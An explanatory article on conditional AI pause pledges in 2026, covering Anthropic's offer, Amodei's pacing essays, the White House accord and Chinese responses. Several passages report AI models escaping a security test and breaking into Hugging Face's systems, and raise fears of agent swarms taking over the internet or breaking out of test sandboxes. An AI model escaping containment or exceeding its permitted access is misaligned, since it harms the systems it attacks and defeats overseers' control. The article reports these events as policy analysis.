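# Conditional AI pause pledges: promises to stop if a rival stops too

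## What a conditional pause pledge is

A conditional pause pledge is a promise to halt or slow AI development if a named rival does the same. The pledger may be a company, a government or a group of researchers. The pledger continues development until the rival meets the terms, so the pledge's effect depends mostly on those terms.

In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, made such a pledge near the end of *When AI builds itself*, an essay on how much of its AI development the company had already handed to AI. They wrote that Anthropic would expect to slow its work or temporarily pause it if rivals "at or near the frontier" did the same, and if developers could verify that others around the world had really stopped. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai also describes the proposal as a conditional, collective suspension across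 several countries, subject to verification.

The pledge is conditional because a developer that stops alone loses its lead to any that continue. Wagman argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that restraint makes sense for each side only if it is confident enough that the other is also held back. Game theorists call this situation an assurance game.

### The six parts of a pledge

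Six questions are enough to take any such pledge apart. The answers below are the ones Anthropic gave in June 2026.

1. Who promises? Here it is a company, which can stop its own work and nobody else's. The wording is also soft: Anthropic "expects" that it would pause, which is less than saying that it will.
2. What would they stop? Frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable models. The essay does not settle which activities that includes, or how much slower counts as slow.
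3. Whose conduct does it depend on? The trigger is the rival conduct that, once established, obliges the pledger to pause. Anthropic names no single rival. It wants several well-resourced laboratories, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions, and any one of them can prevent the pause by refusing.
4. What counts as proof? Verification means checking by inspection, monitoring or intelligence that a party is doing what it promised. Anthropic insists on it and concedes that the means do not yet exist. Even detecting a violation, which is a lower bar than confirming compliance, is hard, since training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos".
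5. How long does it last? "Temporarily", with no number attached.
6. What releases them? The exit condition is the event or date that frees the pledger to resume. Favaro and Clark write that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. They leave all of that for later negotiation.

The June offer is clear about who is making it and roughly whose pause it depends on, but leaves most other terms unspecified. An older proposal, *Coordinated Pausing* by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, defines when a pause would start and end. When a model fails a safety test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain work, and other developers pause related work once notified. They all investigate and fix the problem, then resume when the model meets defined safety thresholds. Under this proposal, developers stop because someone has found a danger, whereas Anthropic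 would stop because its competitors had stopped.

### Pause, pacing and treaty

A unilateral pause is a halt that does not depend on what anyone else does. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, made a partial one in the summer of 2026, suspending some aspects of training for two weeks after a security incident (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). Favaro and Clark grant that one laboratory could pause unilaterally right away, but they think this achieves much less because it mainly changes who is ahead.

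An unconditional call for everyone to stop is a demand that people can sign even if they have nothing of their own to halt. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with technologies that could threaten human existence, published an open letter calling on all laboratories to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that this was because none could be confident the others would follow.

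States negotiate, sign and usually ratify a treaty, and no party can rewrite it alone. A company can make a pledge without anyone else's signature, announcing it in one blog post and withdrawing it in another. Pledges are also much faster to make. Favaro and Clark cite the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union scrapped a whole class of missiles, as proof that verification can work, but they add that such regimes took decades to build.

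Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting training. The word spread in 2026 partly because people who would never agree to a pause could accept it. One of them is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he asks companies to take adequate time to make their models safe, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". The blogger thezvi makes the same distinction about the "Pacing the Frontier" statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The statement's signers at the leading companies asked for the tools to slow down later, not for a slower pace now.

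Pacing, or slowing down work on AI, is one thing a company can pledge to do, with or without a condition. A company that slows its work whatever its competitors do is pacing unilaterally. If it offers to slow down if they do, it has made a conditional pause pledge, even though nobody would stop training.

### What there is to stop

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. That level rises quickly. One common yardstick is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. Anthropic gives figures of about four minutes for its Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for a successor a year later, and 12 hours for another a year after that. A pledge about "frontier" work therefore covers different models every few months, and a developer that counted as a rival in spring may no longer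 count by autumn. A developer's released products may also understate its capabilities. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and revealed within days that a stronger, unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

Training compute is the total calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. For a model of the standard design, a rule of thumb estimates the total as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of data thus needs about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which takes thousands of specialised chips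 running for weeks or months. In a paper on the contest with China, Anthropic calls compute "the most important ingredient for developing frontier AI models". Compute can also be counted, so a pledge can state its limit as a number. Such a limit becomes less effective as better methods get more capability from the same amount of compute.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing a growing share of the work to build their more capable successors. In its full form, a system would design and develop its successor without human help. That had not happened when Favaro and Clark wrote, but the partial form was well under way. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in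 May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. These tasks have a fixed goal, and AI has been slower to take over choosing the goals. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI staff still set the research priorities, and that more than half of the tasks agents completed in four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

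If each AI model helps to build the next, a rival that secretly keeps working through a six-month pause may end up more than six months ahead, because its gains compound. This compounding is also the main reason for wanting a pause.

A pledger could halt any of several activities while the others continue. Large training runs are the obvious candidate. They include pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). During such a delay, researchers can still test new methods on small models and get more out of the large ones they have.

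A developer can pause automated AI research separately. Anthropic introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, and Amodei said the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). A developer can also finish a model and withhold it from release. This keeps the model away from criminals and careless customers, but the developer can still use it internally to build the next one, so a halt to releases does little about recursive self-improvement. Halting chip production would be up to manufacturers and the governments that regulate them. It would eventually constrain every developer, but slowly, because the chips already in data centres would keep working.

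A company that promises to "pause" without saying which of these it means could keep its word by stopping whatever costs it least.

### Company against company, country against country

AI companies compete for customers, staff and investment, while the United States and China compete for economic and military advantage. The incentive looks similar in both races, because any laboratory or country that slows down alone risks defeat. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* summed up this mood in the summer of 2026. But companies and governments have different powers, so a pledge that works in one race can fail in the other.

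US antitrust law would be the first obstacle to a joint pause, even if every leading US company were willing to stop provided the others did. The Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade, and courts ordinarily condemn a deal among competitors to limit output without hearing any justification for it. Felstead sees little legal risk in a company pausing on its own, since there is no agreement to prosecute. The risk rises with firm commitments, duties to notify, verification and penalties for defection, which are the features that would make a joint pause hold. In September 2026 the state legislators Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, urged the laboratories to immediately set up a jointly negotiated pacing framework that third parties could verify. On Felstead's reading, company lawyers might well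 advise against signing it.

An all-American pause would leave Chinese developers free to continue, and the US government has treated that as decisive. That same month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause", Axios reported. In December, Amodei wrote that the US industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China. He rated the chances of China joining as "very low", though worth a try, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). Once a company's offer carries that condition, only Beijing can satisfy it, whatever the company's domestic competitors do.

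A pledge between governments can also fail if companies don't comply. A state can deliver only as much restraint as it can impose on its own developers, and a company with a lot to gain may secretly continue. Legislation would help with both compliance and antitrust. Felstead argues that if a US statute required developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy. In June 2026 he saw no sign that such a statute was near.

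The two races also differ in how a freeze would affect the runner-up. A company in second place might accept a freeze for a while if it kept its customers. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently second.

### Why the idea gained force in 2026

AI progress had sped up, and AI was doing more of the work that drove it. The length of task that models could handle had been doubling every seven months, but by mid-2026 Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months. A slowdown had been a way to prepare for a distant problem, but some of the people building the systems now thought they might need one soon.

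Then, in July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a security test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a widely used online library of AI models. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes OpenAI calling it an "unprecedented cyber incident". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", Axios reported.

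Anthropic had made its offer on 4 June, almost seven weeks before the break-in was disclosed, so the break-in cannot have started the idea. But it gave supporters of restraint an actual event to point to, where earlier they had relied largely on forecasts. It also drew in Altman, until then a leading advocate of faster development.

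## Who has offered to pause, and on what terms

Protesters asked for conditional pledges before the heads of AI laboratories began making them. In September 2025 the campaigner Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office. He asked its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if the other major companies agreed to stop too. In 2026 marchers made the same request of laboratory heads. Agreeing would have committed a company to nothing until the others also agreed. It would also have left open how one company could tell that another had stopped, and when they could all start again.

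### The first answers

At the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and every other country paused as well. He replied "I think so". This committed him to little, because a single hold-out anywhere in the world would release him. He also did not promise that DeepMind would pause if those conditions were met.

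At the same meeting, Amodei said he would prefer AI to arrive more slowly, but that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and an agreement to slow down would be very hard to enforce. He proposed instead to stop selling chips to China. He said this would leave the contest between himself and Hassabis, and he was confident that the two of them could work something out.

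In a February interview with The New York Times, he discussed a slowdown that the United States and China would both make and could both verify. He now treated the difficulty he had raised in Davos as a condition for slowing down.

### Anthropic's written offer

In June, Anthropic offered to slow or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. The offer came in the paper that Favaro and Clark wrote for the company's Anthropic Institute. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) quotes them as wanting more time to deal with the technology's "immense implications" and judging that slowing it effectively would "likely be a good thing". They added that without some global mechanism for coordination, companies and governments would have to make hard decisions about safety under competitive and geopolitical pressure.

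That last point makes the offer partly an appeal to others, because Anthropic can decide to stop but cannot build the mechanism it would need to know when to do so. The Internet Governance Project, a group of academics who study internet policy, was unimpressed and saw an old call for a pause returning with more rational arguments but the same underlying fear that people will lose control of AI.

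Favaro and Clark did not say which countries' laboratories had to take part. The analysis from Fudan University inferred that both the United States and China had to, since well-resourced laboratories in different countries had to act under the same conditions. Amodei said so explicitly in December.

In June, OpenAI also called for an international body on AI. Such a body could one day decide when a pause starts and ends, but the call does not commit OpenAI to pause.

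### What the staff asked for in July

In July, over 1,300 people at frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", according to the US think tank IFP. "Pacing the Frontier" calls on the US government to use international coordination to build the capacity to pace automated AI research. It says that "industry, government, and society at large may need the option to buy time" (quoted by the blogger Reece, 2026) to address new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight.

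Because of the words "may" and "option", someone who thinks AI is moving at the right speed today can consistently sign, as long as they accept that it might later move too fast. IFP breaks the argument into three claims, none of which implies that anyone should slow down now: that the companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that building the option to pace is a good way to deal with those risks.

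The signers made no conditional pledge. They set no trigger for a pause, and as employees they could not bind their companies anyway. Their request was closer to a call for the means of verification that Anthropic's June offer depended on, which did not exist. IFP similarly recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures and draw up joint guidelines on the risks of rapid growth in capabilities.

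Whether an option is enough depends on how soon anyone will need it. In August, *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, traced much of the disagreement about pacing to different expectations about how fast capabilities will advance by default. Someone who expects years of gradual progress can wait for the tools, but someone who expects full automation of AI research within months has reason to want a slowdown before they are ready.

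### Amodei's three steps

Amodei took that further step on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He had thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much about the dangers from them. He compared working on alignment (making AI systems pursue what their developers intend) at that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considered the models of 2026 worth studying, and believed that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

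After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

His plan has three steps. The first is embedded evaluators, outsiders with employee-like access who check what a company is doing. Anthropic committed unilaterally to this step only, and called on governments to require the same of its competitors. In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, the democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

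*‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) describes in more detail how the coordination among democracies would work. Regulation would cover every US frontier laboratory, so that none would lose out by being careful. Meanwhile, the companies would set voluntary standards in talks mediated by the government, with an antitrust waiver to make the talks legal. Amodei prefers "checkpoints", levels of capability that trigger a duty for the developer. For example, if a model can break out of the sealed environments commonly used for testing, its developer would have to get certain alignment properties certified before shipping it. He considers limits on the ingredients of progress, such as training compute or the use of AI to build AI, easier to game.

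Unlike most of the offers here, a checkpoint has the advantage of letting a developer carry on once it meets the standard. But a rule about what a company may ship leaves it free to use an uncertified model internally, including to build the next one. Amodei was most worried about that, so in November he proposed a further rule to cover it.

### How China limits the slowdown

The September plan lets the democracies slow AI development without waiting for China to stop. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), they can slow only by the amount of the lead that American companies hold over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei warned that if the Americans slow by more, the Chinese projects could pull ahead.

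If American companies slow down alone, the most time they can gain before China catches up is the length of their lead. Suppose they are eight months ahead and both sides normally advance at the same speed. If the Americans stop completely, China catches up in eight months, so they gain eight months. If they halve their speed instead, China takes 16 months to catch up, but the Americans make eight months' worth of progress in that time, so they still gain only eight. To get the year or two that Amodei hoped for, they would need a lead of that length, or China would have to slow down as well.

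In an essay about restraint, Amodei asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He also wanted a crackdown on smuggling, China's remote use of data centres abroad, distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) and model theft. These requests fit the essay because they would all lengthen the US lead over China, leaving more room to slow down. China's commerce ministry took the request to Washington as evidence of American hegemony.

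Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei never defines a lead. A country can be ahead in the scores of its best models and behind in robotics, manufacturing or the number of factories that use AI. It can also lose its lead within a month if a rival releases a better model. The objection matters if the lead is to be a term in an agreement, because two honest observers could disagree by many months about how much slowing the rule allows, and a company that didn't want to slow down could choose the measure on which China looked closest.

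The essay also describes what the democracies might agree with Beijing, in four stages of increasing difficulty. By Parekh's account, Amodei considered a ban on using AI for biological weapons feasible, and thought testing models before release through a global standards body would be possible but hard to enforce. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement was "just on the edge of possible", in Parekh's words, and would be modeled on SALT, the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their nuclear missiles. The hardest stage was a full mutual pause, which was already in Amodei's plan in September, though he thought it unlikely any time soon.

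Amodei more firmly rejected a unilateral or permanent stop. The day after the essay appeared, he told CBS that the situation was a warning sign, not a reason to panic or shut everything off, according to Long Yue's *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*, a Chinese report on the interview. Asked about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban artificial superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years, he said a complete ban was the wrong direction because the medical breakthroughs would never come. He also gave a rough idea of how to set the right speed, suggesting that the embedded evaluators could tell a company how fast they were able to keep up, and that this might be one of the limits.

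### What the other chief executives agreed to

Parekh reports that by the evening of 12 September, Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now includes the AI developer xAI, had publicly said yes. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, joined them. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had publicly opposed a slowdown two days earlier.

*Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes Altman's reply: "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Altman also committed OpenAI to giving independent evaluators employee-like access, matching Anthropic's earlier commitment. He made no commitment on speed, but promised to share more soon. His endorsement was not yet a conditional pledge because it included no rate, date or condition about China.

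In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) preferred pacing AI development to pausing it. He had always considered a pause a likely blunder, since the country that halts may have to resume in a worse position. Pacing would let a government speed development up or slow it down depending on how well its institutions were coping. But he wrote that the trouble with getting pacing done was that "no one knows what that means". He warned that until someone worked out the mechanism, opponents would accuse supporters of wanting things they did not want, and supporters would promise benefits that might never come. He expected governments to try pacing eventually anyway, and to adopt a flawed version if nobody had prepared a better one.

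This vagueness probably helped the idea to spread. Four competitors could agree within a day because none of them had to accept a number.

### The November sequel

At the end of November, Amodei added some detail in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing legislation with five elements: risk assessments, tests and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to keep recursive self-improvement from reaching its full form, and pacing. The speed limit would cover what companies do with their models internally, which a checkpoint on releases does not. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a first, voluntary version of this limit.

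None of this requires China's agreement. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answered the objection that China would not slow down by arguing that the United States has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees with both points. They fit the September rule, since precautions of this size use up only part of the lead.

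Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. He qualified the last reason by adding in brackets, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

Those bracketed words are also a promise to pause, but unlike the June offer, this one does not depend on what rivals do. Anthropic would stop unilaterally if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. Outsiders cannot directly observe such a change of mind, and Amodei does not say in that sentence what evidence would cause it. The promise is also hard to reconcile with the argument that a single laboratory achieves little by stopping alone, unless Amodei means that Anthropic would refuse on principle to take part.

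### The post of 6 December

About a week later Amodei wrote on X that if there were "a truly global, verifiable pause that included China, then yes, we should do it". The News International's *Anthropic CEO's global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026) has the fullest version of the post. He put the chances of such a pause at "very low", especially for a long one, but thought it worth trying. Reuters reports that he thought a pause could give researchers at least an extra year or two to work on safety and alignment. He had hoped for the same amount of time from slowing down in September.

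This is the clearest yes that any head of a leading laboratory has given to a full pause, and the condition is plain enough. In June Anthropic had described what it expected to do itself, whereas in December Amodei said what "we" should do, apparently meaning the US industry or the world at large. This makes the pledge weaker than it looks, because only governments could bring about the pause he described, and Anthropic will not have broken its word if they never do.

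He did not expect things to happen that way and thought a different kind of global slowdown was more realistic. The advanced democracies would bring in controls, including security and export measures that hold China back, while the Chinese Communist Party would limit AI at home because it saw AI as a threat to its rule. Each side would slow for its own reasons, without needing a conditional pledge, verification or trust.

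The two statements are nearly consistent on feasibility. "Infeasible" is stronger than "very low", but someone can think an outcome close to impossible and still believe it is worth attempting. The statements are harder to reconcile on desirability, because in November he called a pause undesirable and in December he said that the right sort of pause should happen.

China's participation would remove only one of his three reasons against pausing. If Chinese developers also stopped, an authoritarian state would not build AI first while the pause lasted. But the pause would still delay AI's benefits, and China's participation would not change whether AI can be built safely.

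The length of the stop partly resolves this. On CBS, he rejected a ban that would forfeit the benefits for good. A pause of a year or two would only postpone them, and it would give researchers time to make safe development more likely. In September he had also listed a full pause among the possible deals with Beijing, so the idea was not new to him in December. The most charitable reading is that the November sentence is about stopping for good, or stopping while China carries on, and that the December post is about a temporary stop by everyone.

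That is probably what he meant, and the policy is coherent: no pause without China, a slowdown that stays within the American lead, and a full pause if China joins and others can check. But in November he wrote "stopping or pausing" without qualification, when he could have added "unilaterally". As worded, the two statements conflict on whether a pause is desirable. The December post is more specific, so it is the better guide to his position, but someone in Beijing trying to work out what the company wants could reasonably ask which statement to rely on.

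### The offers compared

The table applies the six questions to each offer that includes some kind of stop or slowdown, and to the protesters' request. A full circle (●) marks a clear answer, a half circle (◐) a loose or partial one, and an empty circle (○) a question left open. The release column, which covers what would let a developer carry on, has the most empty circles. Only the slowdown among democracies includes any such terms, and none of the offers that depend on China do.

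| Offer | Who would stop? | What would stop? | Whose conduct does it depend on? | What counts as proof? | For how long? | What releases them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protesters' request, 2025–26 | ● Each major laboratory | ◐ Frontier development | ● The other major laboratories | ○ | ○ | ○ |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | ◐ He would support it; no promise for DeepMind | ◐ "A pause" | ● Every other company and country | ○ | ○ | ○ |
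| Anthropic, June 2026 | ◐ Anthropic, which "expects" to | ◐ Frontier development, slowed or paused | ◐ Laboratories at or near the frontier, in several countries | ◐ Verification, by means not yet built | ◐ "Temporarily" | ○ Left for negotiation |
| Staff statement, July 2026 | ○ Nobody yet | ◐ Automated AI research, if the need arises | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ |
| Amodei, September 2026: slowdown among democracies | ● Frontier companies in democratic countries | ◐ Growth in capabilities, held at checkpoints | ◐ No rival has to stop, but the lead over China sets the limit | ◐ Embedded evaluators | ◐ Until the lead runs out | ◐ Certified alignment at each checkpoint |
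| Amodei, September 2026: agreement with Beijing | ◐ The democracies and China | ◐ Four options, from AI-made bioweapons to all development | ● China | ○ Difficulty admitted, method open | ○ | ○ |
| Amodei, November 2026: "we would stop" | ● Anthropic | ◐ Building AI | ● Nobody else's | ○ Anthropic's own judgement | ○ | ○ |
| Amodei, December 2026 | ◐ "We", apparently the US industry or the world | ◐ AI development | ● The whole world, including China | ◐ "Verifiable", method open | ◐ Perhaps a year or two | ○ |

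## How Washington and Beijing have answered

Most of the offers depend on whole countries holding back, which only governments can bring about. By early December 2026, neither the US nor the Chinese government had publicly offered to pause if the other did. President Donald Trump had rejected calls for a slowdown. China's foreign ministry had condemned Amodei's September proposal, and when a reporter asked about his December one, the ministry neither accepted nor rejected it.

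### What the Trump administration has said

On 2 June, two days before Anthropic made its offer, the White House acknowledged in an executive order that frontier models carry national security risks, but it preferred voluntary partnerships with companies to compulsory checks before release, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). In July, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to promote US AI products as the best available and to describe other countries' efforts to build rivals from scratch as a waste of time and resources, Hajdari (2026) reports in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*.

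Trump responded to the September calls for a slowdown the day after Amodei's essay appeared. He played down the need for his administration to step in and said that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). A mutual pause is attractive to a country that believes it is ahead only if winning could itself end badly. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, so in his view a pause would give up a victory for very little.

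Bessent objects that the Chinese won't pause. Beijing could in principle remove that objection by agreeing to stop, but a Chinese offer wouldn't remove Trump's, because he wants to win.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar and now co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, argued in June that Anthropic was comparing frontier AI to nuclear weapons while continuing to build it, and that the company wanted government intervention to protect its position against cheaper open-source competitors. He says companies that call for a slowdown are free to slow down themselves.

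That is true of a company acting alone. But the companies had mostly offered to slow down together, or if others did too, which requires the government's help with antitrust law. Sacks in effect invited them to replace their conditional offer with an unconditional promise.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Six companies joined the voluntary agreement, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They also accepted external reviews of their frontier systems but took on no legally binding duties (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). The signatories called the accord "morally binding" and left open the option of making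 it law later (Webindia123, 2026, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*).

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Companies that signed promised to monitor their own work more closely and let outsiders review it, but they did not promise to slow down, and nothing a rival does would oblige them to stop. A signatory that breaks its word risks embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure.

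The accord could still help a later pause, because an auditor who already knows a company's systems can more easily tell whether it has stopped training. The companies probably avoided the antitrust problem that a joint slowdown would raise, since nobody agreed to limit output.

### Beijing's reply in September

China's government answered Amodei's essay within two days. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said on 14 September that all parties should work together on AI, and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of the technology. The state-run newspaper Global Times had been harsher the day before, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, "packed with containment provisions targeting China", in an editorial, ABC News reports.

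Stan remarks that when the commerce ministry alleged hegemony, it treated one executive's blog post as if the White House had written it. Trump had just dismissed the slowdown that Amodei wanted, but the essay's chip restrictions largely continued existing US policy. From Beijing's perspective, the US was already holding China back as the plan proposed, but no government supported the plan's limits on American companies.

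The essay's timing made matters worse, because it came a few days after the FBI and two other US security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models by distillation. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said many AI companies used the technique.

### What Chinese scholars object to

The Global Times also interviewed three Chinese researchers, who argued that Amodei wanted both cooperation and containment. Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms and technology policy, called the proposal groundless and hostile. Xiao Qian, of an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University, noted that Chinese open-source developers are among Anthropic's competitors. Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on embodied AI (AI that controls robots and other machines) at a Shenzhen institute, said that once people describe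 AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company turns into "strategic infrastructure". If so, Beijing has no reason to treat Anthropic's promise as that of a private company. Since a state newspaper chose these three, their comments are better evidence of the official line than of the range of opinion among Chinese scholars.

The analysts at Fudan University had examined Anthropic's June offer at greater length, and most of their objections were practical. Like Anthropic, they thought a halt would be hard to verify, and they added that no agreed standard or independent body existed for checking it. Frontier models change within months or weeks, so several generations might pass while governments negotiated a pause. They also noted that the Pentagon had agreed in May to put AI from eight technology companies on its classified networks. Those agreements cover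 the use of AI, not its training, but they suggest that Chinese inspectors would meet secrecy in the United States too.

The analysts also argued that no pause could cover the thousands of start-ups, academic laboratories and open-source developers working on AI. This objection is weaker against a pause on frontier models, because most of those groups don't have the chips to train one. It would matter more if the pause lasted long enough for them to catch up.

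Like Sacks, the Fudan analysts suspected a commercial motive. Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public three days before publishing its offer, and a reputation for safety could raise the price of those shares. It also released two new models five days after the offer, which the analysts saw as inconsistent with calling for a halt. But Anthropic had offered to stop if others did, so continuing while they continued did not break its promise. The release is better evidence of how little a conditional offer restricts a company until somebody accepts it.

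### A slowdown and chip controls in one proposal

Amodei's plan pairs a slowdown with chip controls, which are meant to lengthen the lead that the democracies would use up by slowing. American companies would slow down by choice, and only as much as their lead allowed, while China would slow down because it could not buy the chips. Amodei wrote that global pacing would require cooperation with China, but also that a Chinese lead would be a "grave danger" to the world. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Amodei wanted China to cooperate in keeping itself behind.

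Lizzi C. Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute's Center for China Analysis, told the Associated Press that each country wants to prevent the other from gaining "a tech chokepoint". She said that, from Beijing's perspective, it is unclear what safety cooperation would look like if the United States also restricts China's access to the most advanced computing power.

Supporters of the controls can reply that the controls create leverage for a deal. A government that expects to catch up soon has little reason to accept a freeze. If the controls lead it to expect that it will fall further behind, a mutual pause looks better than continuing the race. Washington could also offer to relax the controls in return for a pause it could verify. If it relaxed them first, it would have less to offer.

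This reply works only if Washington is willing to make the trade and Beijing believes it is. If Chinese leaders expect the controls to stay whatever they do, pausing would slow their progress without getting them any chips. Amodei's warning about a Chinese lead gives them some reason to expect that, because the danger he describes would return as soon as the pause ended.

The leverage may also be smaller than its supporters think. In March 2026 the leading American model was only 2.7% ahead of the leading Chinese one by a measure in Stanford University's AI Index. Hajdari cites this gap as a reason to doubt that China would agree to slow down. One benchmark is not enough to determine who is winning, but if Chinese leaders believe the gap is closing despite the controls, they have less reason to make concessions to have them lifted. Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, could have proposed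 such a trade at their September summit, but neither government reported one in its account of what they agreed on AI.

### The September summit and the hotline

The two governments had already agreed in May, at a summit in Beijing, to start a new round of talks on AI safety. Former US officials argued that such talks would help Washington learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Bessent met Chinese officials the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington, which ran from 23 to 25 September. At the weekend meeting, the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

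China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed the results of the visit in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). Under the seventh item, the two sides agreed to hold an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and to set up a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents.

The White House fact sheet contains almost the same commitments as the Chinese version, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two side by side. The main difference is that the White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese ministry called it AI throughout.

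After the Trump-Xi summit, neither government reported a conditional offer to pause or any agreement to slow down. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the meeting had produced "no specific new AI developments". Trump said he intended to leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", while Xi said AI should remain under human control. Either leader may have raised a pause in private, but an unannounced offer puts no public pressure on the other side to answer.

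Some observers compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November the governments still had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026).

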